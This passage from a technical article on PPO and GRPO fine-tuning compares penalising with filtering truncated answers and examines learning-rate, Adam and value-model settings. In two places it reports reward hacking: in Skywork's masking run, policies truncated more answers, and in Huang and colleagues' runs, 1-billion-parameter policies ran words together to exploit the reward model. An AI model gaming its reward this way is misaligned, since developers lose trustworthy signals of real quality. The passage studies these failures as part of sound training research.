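Clipping the value model's updates limits sudden changes but slows learning. With Huang and colleagues' setting of 0.2, moving a prediction more than 0.2 points towards its target in one cycle doesn't reduce the loss any further. If the value model predicts 1 just before the cap, moving to −1 takes about 10 cycles at that pace, and moving to −40 takes about 205, roughly a tenth of their run. Updates from other tokens can move the prediction faster, but until it catches up, each truncated answer produces a large negative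 surprise.

### Signs of a badly sized penalty

A developer can check the penalty before PPO begins by sampling a few hundred answers from the SFT model and measuring the share without an EOS token, the lowest scores among finished answers, and the reward model's scores for answers that reach the length cap. If many finished answers score below the penalised ones, the penalty is too small. If the penalised scores are many standard deviations below the finished ones, whitening is likely to hide differences in quality.

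During training, the main measurements should change in different ways, though other faults can produce some of the same signs:

| Measurement | Penalty too small | Penalty too large |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers with an EOS token | Stays low or falls | Rises quickly to nearly 100% |
| Answer length | Rises towards the cap | Falls well below the cap |
| Average score, with penalties | Can rise even as truncation continues | Jumps early, then levels off |
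| Average score of finished answers | May fall or improve slowly | Hardly improves, or falls |
| Value model's loss | Little sign of trouble | Spikes when truncated answers appear |

The average score can be especially misleading. In the example with 10% truncation and a fixed score of −40, the batch average is −3.1. Halving truncation raises it to −1.05, even if the finished answers are no better. With a fixed score of −1, the same change raises the average by only 0.1.

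Truncated answers usually scored 0, so reducing truncation could raise accuracy without better reasoning. *Skywork* therefore tracked the share of truncated answers and the accuracy of finished answers separately. The accuracy of finished answers began to improve only after step 100.

The logs that Hugging Face describes for TRL include the EOS count, the average score, the value model's loss and the share of value updates that clipping affects. They don't include a separate average score for finished answers, so a developer would need to add one. Either a large penalty or a high learning rate could cause a spike in the value loss. If the spikes occur only in batches with truncated answers and shrink when the developer reduces the penalty, the penalty is the more likely cause.

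## Should truncated reasoning be penalised or ignored?

A summary that hits the response cap has usually just failed to stop, but a mathematical solution that hits it may be sound reasoning that needed more tokens. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens of working before they give an answer, which a program then checks. If the cap cuts off the response before the answer, the program normally scores it as wrong. Some developers keep this score as a penalty. Others leave truncated outputs out of the loss so that they don't change the policy, which is called *overlong filtering* or masking.

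Penalising truncated responses can teach the policy to avoid good reasoning because it was long. Filtering them out prevents this but also removes the incentive to finish. A wrong answer still lowers the probability of the tokens that led to it, while a response that reaches the length cap is not penalised, so on a hard problem the policy does better by never answering.

The clearest experiments on this question train models on mathematics, and most use GRPO or a close variant, without a value model. Their findings about incentives also apply to PPO, because the incentives depend on how the program scores a truncated answer, but the strength of the effect may differ. GRPO gives every token of a truncated 8,000-token solution the same negative advantage, including the sound steps at the start. In PPO with $\lambda = 0.95$, a negative temporal-difference error at the length cap has only 0.6%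 of its weight 100 tokens earlier, so the penalty mostly affects the end of the answer until the value model learns to expect truncation. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty reaches every token at full weight.

### DAPO's filter and soft penalty

*DAPO* reports the best-known result in favour of filtering. The team trained Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained model that had not been fine-tuned, on problems with whole-number answers. A correct answer scored 1 and anything else −1. With plain GRPO and a penalty for truncation, the model solved 30% of the problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition. When the team left truncated answers out of the loss, the model solved 36% and training was more stable.

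The team then added a higher upper clip limit, which brought the score to 38%, and a *soft overlong penalty*, which brought it to 41%. The soft penalty starts before the cap and grows with length:

$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & |y| \le L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} \\[4pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}}) - |y|}{L_{\text{cache}}} & L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} < |y| \le L_{\max} \\[4pt] -1 & |y| > L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

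Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $L_{\max}$ is the cap and $L_{\text{cache}}$ is the length of the buffer before it. DAPO used a cap of 20,480 tokens and a buffer of 4,096, so the penalty begins after 16,384 tokens. The program adds it to the score for correctness. An answer of 18,432 tokens is halfway through the buffer and loses half a point:

| Length of the answer | Penalty | Total if correct | Total if wrong |
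|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 tokens | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 18,432 tokens | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 20,000 tokens | −0.88 | 0.12 | −1.88 |
| Cut off at 20,480 tokens, no answer | −1 | – | −2 |

Inside the buffer, another 1,024 tokens lower the reward by a quarter of a point. A correct answer is worth two points more than a wrong one, so the extra tokens raise the expected reward only if they increase the chance of a correct answer by more than 12.5 percentage points. With a hard cutoff, a correct answer one token below the cap gets full credit, so only the risk of overrunning favours finishing earlier.

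A sound solution that needs 21,000 tokens still scores −2 under the soft penalty, which is worse than a short wrong guess. DAPO's results also don't show whether a soft penalty is better than a hard one, because each run added a change to the previous run. The gain from 30% to 36% comes from a direct comparison of filtering with a penalty, but the gain from 38% to 41% measures only what the soft penalty added to a system that already had the earlier changes.

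### Why Skywork kept the penalty

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* reaches the opposite conclusion from a run in which the cap of about 8,000 tokens (8K) initially cut off around 40% of answers. Its analysis starts from a simple identity. If a correct answer scores 1 and everything else 0, the average reward on a prompt is

$$\text{average reward} = \text{share finished} \times \text{accuracy of finished answers}.$$

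If 60% of answers finish and half of those are correct, the average reward is 0.30. If the policy then learns to finish 90% of its answers, but only 40% of those are correct, the average reward rises to 0.36. Skywork's run followed this pattern during its first 100 steps, with a sharp drop in the accuracy of finished answers.

The team tried to correct this by masking truncated answers in two ways. One removes them from the group before calculating the advantages. The other keeps them in the group average, then sets their own advantages to zero. Take a group with one correct answer, one wrong answer and two truncated ones:

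| Treatment | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Each truncated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Mask before calculating advantages | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Mask after calculating advantages | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |

Masking before the calculation raised the accuracy of finished answers. But the share of truncated answers rose steadily and overall training accuracy fell, which the team regarded as a form of reward hacking. The table shows how this can happen. A wrong answer has an advantage of −1 and a truncated one has 0, so GRPO discourages wrong answers but not truncated ones.

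Masking afterwards gave results between the other two, which also fits the arithmetic. If a group contains two correct answers and two truncated ones, the truncated answers still lower the group average, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and some pressure to finish remains. If the program removes the truncated answers first, the two correct ones are equal and neither has any advantage.

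The team then tested the three models with a 32K-token limit, where truncation was rare. All three were equally accurate on AIME 2024, but the model trained without a mask gave shorter answers. In the full training recipe, the 8K stage shortened the released mathematics model's average answer from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 at similar accuracy. Accuracy and length both rose when the team later raised the cap. Skywork therefore kept the negative advantages for truncated answers.

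The run that masked answers before calculating the advantages had fewer answers to learn from, as the team also mentions, and the share of masked answers grew during training. Having fewer answers may have offset some benefit from cleaner scores, leaving accuracy at 32K equal. A fairer test would have replaced the masked answers with new ones, so that each update used the same number.

### What changes with a longer cap

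Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, compared filtering with a penalty at four caps. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, first at 8K tokens, then at 16K, 24K and 32K. About 30% of answers exceeded the 8K cap at the start, and filtering helped noticeably. It helped less at 16K and made almost no difference at 24K. At 32K, the model trained with the penalty did better on mathematics and on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems:

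| Test (% correct) | Filtered, 32K test limit | Penalised, 32K test limit | Filtered, 64K test limit | Penalised, 64K test limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 73.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 64.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.0 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 54.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 45.1 | 48.0 | 45.7 | 48.7 |

The team thinks the penalty helped by teaching the model to fit its reasoning into 32K tokens. The mathematics results support this, since most of the advantage disappears when both models have 64K tokens. The gap of about 3 points on LiveCodeBench v6 remains, so concise answers cannot fully explain it.

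The mathematics gaps are also small. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* reports that sampling alone gives AIME 2024 scores a standard deviation of 0.7 points when averaged over 64 attempts per problem. The difference between two such scores would have a standard deviation of about 1 point, so a gap of 1.2 could easily be chance. DAPO's 6-point gain from filtering is harder to attribute to chance, even though it averaged only 32 attempts.

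Each stage started from the previous stage's filtered model, so the 32K result supports switching to a penalty late in training. It doesn't show what would happen to a model trained with the penalty throughout.

The two teams disagree most directly at the 8K cap, where Skywork did not find a lasting benefit from masking but the AceReason team did. Their initial truncation rates were fairly similar, so neither the cap nor the truncation rate explains the disagreement. The teams used different starting models and problems, and Skywork took two gradient steps per batch while the AceReason team took one. No experiment has separated the effects of these differences.

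A tight early length cap can help even if accuracy falls at first. In the AceReason runs, AIME 2025 accuracy dropped from 48.4% to 44.6% during the 8K stage, then reached 56.7% at 16K. A run that skipped the 8K stage levelled off at 51.8%. The team suspects that the tight cap taught the model to compress its reasoning, which left more room for hard problems later.

In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Qwen3-8B at different length caps, using PPO's clipped loss without a value model, and examined the truncated answers. Filtering out truncated answers helped substantially at 8K and much less at 20K. The truncated answers at 20K were more often repetitive or showed no sign of ending, while more of those at 8K were long but coherent reasoning.

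The cap may matter because it affects how many truncated answers are loops of repeated text and how many are unfinished solutions. A low score is correct for loops, and filtering them out discards useful evidence of failure, but the same score is often wrong for unfinished solutions. The length results fit this explanation less well. Filtering removes the direct pressure to shorten answers, and it led to longer answers than the penalty at 20K, but it led to shorter ones at 8K.

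In fine-tuned models trained without filtering, the share of truncated answers that repeated themselves and failed to stop grew during training. Surprisingly, with filtering, that share fell and stayed low. *Tricks or Traps?* takes this as a sign that filtering helps the policy learn when to produce its EOS token. But the share can also fall because more answers of other kinds are truncated. If 50 of 100 truncated answers are repetitive loops and filtering lets another 100 sound solutions run past the length limit, the share falls from 50% to 25% although the number of loops hasn't changed. The total number of loops would be better evidence about stopping.

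### Using truncation to shorten answers

Some developers set a tight cap to make a model use fewer tokens when reasoning. In *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 under three caps and treated truncated answers as wrong. With a cap of 8,192 tokens, average length across four tests fell by 71% and average accuracy fell from 56.9% to 55.3%. With a cap of 4,096, accuracy fell to 49.4%.

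Accuracy fell most on hard problems. On AIME 2024, it fell from 28.9% to 24.8% with the larger cap and to 19.2% with the smaller one. Before training, over 75% of the model's AIME answers exceeded 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% of its answers on the easier MATH500 test. A single cap therefore penalises answers to hard problems far more often than answers to easy ones.

*DLER* starts from the same model and sets nearly the same cap, but gets a different outcome. Its rule is just as blunt, giving 0 to anything over 4,000 tokens, but it also changed three other parts of training. It normalised rewards across the batch, which stopped accuracy from falling even before the other changes. It raised the upper clip limit so that PPO-style clipping no longer held back rare words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning. It also replaced prompts on which all 16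 answers got the same score with newly sampled ones.

The last repair matters because, at the start of training, all 16 answers to nearly half the prompts scored 0, mainly because they all hit the length cap. When every answer gets the same reward, GRPO gets no training signal from the group, not even one that favours shorter answers. Later, all 16 answers were correct for almost 40% of prompts, mostly easy problems with short answers. In a run that kept these prompts, answer length settled at about 2,000 tokens and the model left half its budget unused.

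| Model and measure | Before training | After DLER |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, AIME 2024 accuracy | 29.8% | 34.4% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, average length | 10,499 tokens | 2,466 tokens |
| 7 billion parameters, AIME 2024 accuracy | 55.4% | 55.6% |
| 7 billion parameters, average length | 7,747 tokens | 2,405 tokens |

The smaller model gained 4.6 points on AIME with a 4,000-token cap, whereas the earlier experiment lost 9.7 points with a 4,096-token cap. Other settings differed between the two teams, so this isn't a controlled comparison of the repairs. But the gain shows that a severe truncation penalty need not reduce accuracy, even on hard problems. The DLER team also tried more elaborate length penalties with the same repairs and found that they mainly traded accuracy against length.

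The recipe worked less well on a stronger 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model. With a cap of 6,000 tokens, average length fell by 55%, but AIME accuracy fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. The team blames the public training problems, which were too easy for that model. The cap could also have contributed, since the model's AIME answers had averaged 9,899 tokens before training.

A more selective approach is to penalise length only where the extra text is probably unnecessary. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) trims unusually long responses after sampling, but only on prompts that the policy already solves reliably, and then scores the trimmed text again. If all eight responses to a prompt are correct, GRPO normally gives each of them zero advantage. But if trimming removes the final answer from the longest response, its advantage becomes −2.65 and each of the others gets +0.38. Long responses to problems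 that the policy often fails aren't trimmed, so they may still lead to a solution. The method needs several responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't transfer directly to PPO with one response per prompt.

### Explaining the disagreement

The error a penalty introduces depends on how often the cap cuts off answers and how many of those answers would have been correct. If the cap cuts off 40% of answers and half of them would have been correct, 20% of the batch gets the wrong score. If it cuts off 2% and one in ten would have been correct, only 0.2% does. Filtering out truncated answers would remove a serious error in the first case and almost none in the second, but in both cases it would weaken the pressure on the model to finish within the cap.

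This explains why filtering helped less as the AceReason team raised its cap. It can't explain everything, because Skywork's first stage is close to the first case, yet masking brought no lasting gain. When many responses are truncated, the policy can also easily earn more reward by finishing more often, and what it learns from doing so may persist after the cap is raised.

The result also depends on how long the model trains before it is tested. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) varied the share of truncated answers that were masked while training coding models. With more masking, performance reached its first peak sooner, then declined and levelled off. With less masking, it improved for longer and reached a higher peak. Filtering could therefore look better in a short experiment, and the penalty better in a longer one with the same settings.

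More masking also made answers grow faster and settle closer to the cap. Masking 30% of the eligible answers made length grow about as fast as masking all of them. The eligibility rule excluded incorrect answers and answers whose last 128 tokens repeated the 128 before them, so the program could still penalise obvious loops. That makes more sense than treating all truncated answers alike, but a check for exact repetition will miss answers that repeat the same reasoning in different words.

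A moderate amount of truncation may not need special treatment. In *PAEC* (2026), a cap of 3,072 tokens truncated about a tenth of answers at first, and fewer as the policy adapted. *PAEC* acknowledges that a larger budget might help models that depend on longer reasoning, so the fall in truncation alone doesn't show that the cap did no harm.

### PPO with a value model

No controlled comparison of penalties and filtering in PPO with a value model appears to exist, even in work from 2026. A value model also allows a third treatment, called *bootstrapping*, in which PPO replaces the missing score with the value model's estimate of the reward the unfinished answer would still have earned.

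*Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) uses this idea to train on answers that the policy hasn't finished writing. It assumes that one more token would hardly change the prediction, so the value after the last token equals the value just before it. Suppose the value model predicts 0.50, 0.60 and 0.40 before the last three tokens in front of the cap. With $\gamma = 1$, $\lambda = 0.95$ and no KL penalty, the three treatments give these advantages:

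| Treatment | Third-last token | Second-last token | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed score of −1 | −1.35 | −1.53 | −1.40 |
| Filtering | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bootstrapping | −0.09 | −0.20 | 0 |

The penalty lowers the probability of all three tokens, whatever they contributed. If the response is filtered out, the policy learns nothing from it. With bootstrapping, the policy still learns that the second-to-last token made success less likely, because the predicted chance of success fell from 0.60 to 0.40 after it. The cutoff itself adds no penalty.

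Bootstrapping was designed to make training more efficient, and it suits an answer that the program has only interrupted. At a final cap, it has the same weakness as filtering, because an answer that never ends is credited with whatever value the model predicts for it. That prediction can be too high if the value model is trained only on answers that finish. A developer who filters truncated answers from the policy's loss has to decide separately whether to keep them in the value model's loss. If they are kept with a low score, the value model learns that long, wandering answers tend to fail, and its falling predictions can discourage such answers before they reach the cap.

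*ESPO* (2026) adds early stopping to PPO and measures how many correct answers its stopping rule would have spoiled. To do this, the team let the answers run to their natural end and masked the tokens after the point where the rule would have cut them. To help choose between penalties and filtering, a developer could run a similar check with an ordinary cap by letting a few hundred truncated answers continue and checking the results. If many are correct, the penalty is discouraging sound reasoning, and a longer cap or temporary filtering is worth trying. If nearly all of them are wrong or never finish, the low score is accurate and there is little reason to remove it.

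## What does the learning rate do to a PPO run?

The learning rate sets how far each PPO step moves the policy, while the score for a truncated answer mainly affects the direction. If the rate is too low, the policy hardly changes during the run. If it is too high, one step can move the policy so far that the advantages from the current batch are no longer a good guide. PPO's clip is meant to prevent this, but it protects less well against a high rate than one might expect.

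### Why clipping cannot replace a small step

Every probability ratio starts at 1, so the clip cannot limit the first step on a batch, however large that step is. On later steps, the clip removes the gradient of a token whose ratio has already passed its clipping limit.

Suppose a token has a positive advantage, the upper clipping limit on the probability ratio is 1.2, and each step at some base learning rate raises the token's log probability by 0.05. This increase is proportional to the learning rate.

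| Learning rate | Ratio after the first step | Steps until the clip removes the gradient | Ratio at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.05 | 4 | 1.22 |
| 2 × base | 1.11 | 2 | 1.22 |
| 4 × base | 1.22 | 1 | 1.22 |
| 8 × base | 1.49 | 1 | 1.49 |
| 16 × base | 2.23 | 1 | 2.23 |

With a learning rate up to four times the base rate, the gradient disappears soon after the ratio passes 1.2. At sixteen times the base rate, the token's probability more than doubles before clipping takes effect.

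The clip doesn't bring the token back either. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (Lian, 2025) explains that the clipped objective is flat beyond the limit, so a policy far outside the range scores the same as one at its edge. PPO therefore cannot enforce a strict trust region, a fixed bound on the distance between the old and new policies. Its predecessor, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), limited the KL divergence, but only on average. Lian cites earlier work in which the largest divergence was several orders of magnitude above that average limit. A developer who watches only the average could likewise miss a large jump at a few tokens, such as the EOS token, which occurs only once per answer.

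### How Adam sets the size of a step

PPO programs usually change the weights with Adam or its variant AdamW. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient $g$ and another, $v$, of its square. With the most common settings, and leaving out a correction for the first steps, the rule is

$$m_t = 0.9\,m_{t-1} + 0.1\,g_t, \qquad v_t = 0.999\,v_{t-1} + 0.001\,g_t^2, \qquad \text{step} = \eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\kappa}.$$

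Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\kappa$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every gradient were ten times as large, $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ would both be ten times as large, and the step would stay almost the same. A weight whose gradient never changes moves by about $\eta$ per step, whatever the size of that gradient.

A larger missing-EOS penalty can therefore change the direction of PPO's steps as well as their size. Suppose that good finished answers push a weight up with a strength of 1 and truncated answers push it down with a strength of 0.5. Adam raises the weight by about $\eta$ per step. If a larger penalty triples the downward push, the total changes from +0.5 to −0.5, and Adam lowers the weight by the same amount. Whitening also shifts the balance toward the penalty, because a large penalty shrinks the whitened differences among finished answers.

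This cancellation is incomplete when the gradient changes suddenly, because Adam's averages adjust slowly. If a steady gradient of 1 jumps to 10 for a single batch with several truncated answers, the step for that batch is 1.8 times its usual size, and the running average $m$ carries the rest of the effect into later steps.

The constant $\kappa$ also matters when gradients are tiny. Huang and colleagues set it to 10⁻⁵. If the gradient over a billion weights has a length of 1, the typical gradient per weight is about 3 × 10⁻⁵, not much larger than $\kappa$. Making all the gradients ten times smaller would then cut the typical step to about a third. So the scale of the rewards can matter a little, but much less than the learning rate.

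Because Adam divides by the gradient's usual size, it also takes sizeable steps when the gradient is mostly noise. A weight whose gradient is purely random still moves by about 0.23$\eta$ in a typical step. Over 100 steps, it drifts about 10$\eta$ from its starting point, compared with 100$\eta$ for a weight with a steady gradient. Doubling the learning rate doubles both distances, so a high rate is especially risky when the advantages are unreliable.

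### How passes over a batch multiply the rate

With a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and four passes, a weight can move about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ per batch. One pass at 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ allows the same movement, but that single step is never clipped. With four smaller steps, the program recalculates the gradient after each of the first three, and the clip can act each time.

Four passes over one batch at the original rate also amplify sampling errors, such as a lucky score for a rambling answer, more than one pass over each of four batches. Each pass repeats the batch's errors, so an error repeated in four steps has four times the effect it has in one. With four separate batches, independent errors partly cancel, and their combined effect is typically only twice that of one step. A developer who adds passes may therefore need a lower rate, even though the clip also applies to the extra steps. The alternative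 is to use fewer passes, as the Tülu 3 team did for its largest model.

The share of clipped tokens on each pass can help diagnose the problem. If many tokens are already outside the clipping range on the second pass, the first step was too large and the learning rate is the natural setting to reduce. If the share grows only on the third and fourth passes, fewer passes might be enough.

Momentum weakens the clip further. When the clip sets a token's gradient to zero, Adam still carries nine-tenths of its running average of past gradients into the next step. The weights can therefore keep moving in a direction that no longer improves the clipped objective.

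### A direct comparison of two rates

In a December 2025 experiment, Lian compared two learning rates for PPO, 1 × 10⁻⁶ and a higher one. Both runs trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

The policy's *entropy* fell faster at the higher rate. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over possible next tokens, so its answers become more predictable as entropy falls. Accuracy improved at both rates, but at the higher rate it rose sooner, reached a higher level and fluctuated more. Lian labels this as accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, although the training problems came from Countdown.

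These curves fit the conclusion that a smaller rate stabilises training, but the higher rate gave better accuracy. A developer who saves many versions of the policy and tests each one might prefer the higher rate. It is riskier for someone who has to use the last version, because the run may end during a dip.

The gains from PPO in the same study were also small. GSM8K accuracy rose from 48.4% to 50.3%, and the standard error of a score near 50% on that test's 1,319 problems is about 1.4 points. Sampling error affects both learning rates equally, so it doesn't explain why one curve would be rougher. But two runs on one small model are weak evidence for any particular learning rate.

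Another of Lian's experiments suggests that the fall in entropy is not the main danger of a high learning rate, at least for short runs. An entropy bonus made the policy explore more, with more clipped tokens and a larger KL divergence, but accuracy was lower throughout the 520 training steps. Low entropy could still cause trouble later, because a predictable policy tries fewer alternatives. If it nearly always stops at the same point, PPO has few shorter or longer answers to compare, and an early tendency toward a certain length becomes hard to change.

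### Warm-up, decay and the value model

A *warm-up* raises the learning rate gradually from near zero at the start of a run. This can help because, in standard versions of Adam, the first step moves every weight by the full learning rate (apart from the effect of $\kappa$), even if its gradient is tiny and mostly noise. These versions correct the two averages for starting at zero, so $m/\sqrt{v}$ is +1 or −1 after one batch. A linear warm-up over 100 steps to a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ would reduce the first step to 3 × 10⁻⁸.

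*Decay* lowers the rate as training continues, which reduces fluctuations late in a run and makes the result depend less on when training stops. If the rate falls linearly to zero, three-quarters of the possible movement happens in the first half of the run. With this schedule, a longer run also makes the rate fall more slowly from the beginning. After one million answers, the rate would be zero in a run of one million but half its initial value in a run of two million.

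The policy and the value model can have different learning rates because their errors have different consequences. The policy generates the answers in the next batch, so a bad step can spoil the data for later ones. Errors in the value model are easier to correct with new answers, and the value model must also keep up with a changing policy. These are reasons to give the value model a higher rate. But its target is the reward of a single sampled answer, which is noisy, and its squared loss gives disproportionate weight to extreme scores such as a large missing-EOS penalty. A lower rate makes the value model less likely to overfit to such scores.

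*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained the policy at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ and the value model at 5 × 10⁻⁶, and updated only the value model for the first 30 steps. Its experiments compared reward models, not learning rates, so they don't show that this 2:1 ratio is better than any other.

Only a separate learning rate reliably slows the value model down. Reducing the weight of the value loss has little effect when the value model shares no weights with the policy. The factor of 0.1 that Huang and colleagues use makes all of the value model's gradients ten times smaller, but Adam cancels most of the change.

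Training the value model first has better experimental support than a warm-up of the learning rate. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, measured the quality of the value model by its *explained variance*,

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(G - V)}{\operatorname{Var}(G)},$$

where $G$ is the final reward and $V$ the value model's prediction. If half the answers score 1 and half score 0, the rewards have a variance of 0.25. Prediction errors with a variance of 0.30 would give an EV of −0.2. PPO would then get less noisy advantages by subtracting the average reward than by using the value model at all.

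In a PPO run with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, EV stayed low for about the first 150 steps. During this period, gradients were unusually large and the success rate was low and unstable. When the team trained the value model alone for 200 steps before training the policy, the policy learnt faster and more steadily on both Sokoban and FrozenLake, another grid game.

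Using the average reward instead of the value model's predictions for the first 50 or 25 steps also helped. The policy still learnt from the start, so the trouble came from the bad predictions and not from early policy updates themselves. A learning-rate warm-up makes the steps based on those predictions smaller and gives the value model some time to improve, but it doesn't directly improve the predictions.

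Both games give a reward for success or failure, so the value model had no reward model to start from. In summarisation, the value model usually starts from the reward model, which Huang and colleagues expect to improve the first policy gradients. But it also inherits the reward model's odd outputs partway through an answer. In their "Been with GF" example, the output falls from −4.99 at "GF" to −7.04 at "for". A value model with the same weights would rate the word "for" as 2.05 points worse than expected, with no evidence that it was a mistake. Training the value model alone for a few steps could remove some of these false signals before they affect the policy.

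### Why a good rate does not carry over

The best learning rate depends on the batch size. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* tested this with GRPO and eight answers per prompt.

In these 2026 experiments, the learning curves for batches of 64 to 1,024 prompts were nearly identical when the learning rate grew with the square root of the batch size. When the batch doubled from 128 to 256 prompts but the learning rate stayed fixed, the model learnt more slowly from the same number of answers.

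One reason for the square root is the way Adam computes its steps. When noise dominates the gradient, averaging over $B$ answers makes the useful part of each step about $\sqrt{B}$ times as large. But a fixed supply of answers allows $1/B$ times as many steps, so progress at learning rate $\eta$ is proportional to $\eta\sqrt{B}/B = \eta/\sqrt{B}$. Doubling the batch at a fixed rate cuts progress to about 71%, and multiplying the rate by 1.41 restores it. By this rule, a developer who raised Huang and colleagues' batch from 512 to 2,048 answers would raise the rate from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 6 × 10⁻⁶. The rule comes from GRPO, and repeated passes over the same answers could change it in PPO.

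Many developers freeze the original model and train only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. The most common kind is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that the best learning rate for LoRA is about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. A rate that works for full fine-tuning could therefore be far too low for an adapter. The finding comes from supervised training of models of a single size, so it is only a starting point for a PPO search.

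The best learning rate also depends on the number of trainable layers, or blocks. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained only the last few blocks of models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and used the results to predict the best rate for training more of them. The relation depended on the numerical precision used to add up the weight changes, probably because of rounding. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, neighbouring numbers near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of 3 × 10⁻⁶ to a weight of 0.02 is lost if the weight is stored only in that format. With a 32-bit copy of the weights, such changes add up. The experiments used supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, which does not sample during training, rather than PPO.

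The clearest evidence on how the best learning rate changes with model size comes from pretraining. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) found that, at a fixed batch size, the best rate is roughly proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.54. By that rule, a model with 6.9 billion parameters would need about a third of the rate of a 1-billion-parameter model. No comparable test for PPO appears to exist.

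### One rate for three model sizes

Huang and colleagues used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ for all three of their model sizes, with four random seeds each. This generally worked. Larger models produced better summaries, and in comparisons judged by GPT-3.5, summaries from the best 6.9-billion-parameter model beat the human-written references nearly 80% of the time. A single rate can therefore work for models whose sizes differ by a factor of seven, but without runs at other rates, we can't tell how much better each size might have done.

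In two of the runs with the 1-billion-parameter model, the policies learnt to run words together, in strings such as "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedme". Their KL divergence from the SFT model reached about 50 and 85. They earned higher rewards even after the KL penalty, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the references less than 20% of the time.

With at most 53 tokens per summary, a divergence of 85 means that a typical token was about five times as likely under the policy as under the reference model. The clip could not have prevented this. Even if it had held every ratio to 1.2 in every cycle, a probability could have grown fivefold in nine cycles, and the run had about 1,950. At a coefficient of 0.05, the KL penalty subtracted 4.25 points for the drift, but the reward model scored the odd text highly enough to offset this.

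The reward model is at least as plausible a cause as the learning rate. The 1-billion-parameter reward model agreed with GPT-3.5, the judge, on only about 40% of comparisons, against 72.6% for the 2.8-billion model and 76.7% for the 6.9-billion model. A policy trained to score higher on the 1-billion model could therefore easily do worse when GPT-3.5 judged it. Results also varied between seeds at the same learning rate, and the team had no matching runs at a lower rate.

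The learning rate is less likely to be the sole cause of the failures because they occurred in the smallest model. If PPO followed the pretraining rule that larger models need lower learning rates, a shared rate would be most excessive for the largest model.

The learning rate probably affected when the runs failed. Smaller steps would have needed more answers to reach the same KL divergence, perhaps more than the million in the run. To separate the two causes, one could repeat the failed runs at several learning rates, with the same reward models and seeds, and compare win rates at equal KL divergence. If the win rates matched, the learning rate would only have changed how quickly the policy reached the bad summaries. If the lower rate gave better summaries at the same divergence, the large steps would also have made the summaries worse.

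## How sensitive is PPO to these choices?

Researchers often call PPO sensitive, but they can mean three different things. Results may change a lot when a developer changes the learning rate or the missing-EOS penalty. They may also vary a lot between runs with identical settings but different random seeds, which affect the tokens the policy samples. Finally, settings that work on one task may fail on another. A finer search over settings helps only with the first problem. Developers need to repeat runs to account for seed noise and search again on each task when settings transfer poorly.

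Seed noise is easy to mistake for an effect of the settings. If a developer runs each setting with $k$ seeds and averages the win rates, the variance among those averages is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{averages}) = \sigma^2_{\text{settings}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seeds}}}{k}.$$

The first term is the real effect of the settings, and the second is noise that remains even if the settings make no difference. With one run per setting and a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds, the best of 16 equally good settings would score about 7 points higher than the worst on average. A spread of 7 points or less in such a search is therefore weak evidence that the settings matter.

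### A search over 16 combinations

He et al. make one of the most direct claims that PPO is sensitive. They used PPO as a baseline for their own method, direct advantage regression (DAR), which fine-tunes a policy on its own answers and gives better answers more weight. They trained Qwen2-7B on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering requests helpfully and responding harmlessly to sensitive requests. They capped summaries at 64 tokens and the other responses at 256. Qwen2-72B-Instruct scored each answer from 1 to 10.

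The team tested every combination of four learning rates (7 × 10⁻⁷, 1 × 10⁻⁶, 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁶) and four missing-EOS penalties (5, 10, 20 and 40). They ran this search only on the helpfulness data and chose a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ with a penalty of 10. They list no separate PPO settings for the other two tasks.

GPT-4-Turbo then compared each method's answers to 1,000 test prompts with the reference model's answers. The table gives the win rate and average answer length of each method's best checkpoint, averaged over three seeds. DPO (direct preference optimisation) learns from comparisons between pairs of answers. The offline version used human comparisons collected in advance, and the online version used an AI judge's comparisons of the policy's latest answers.

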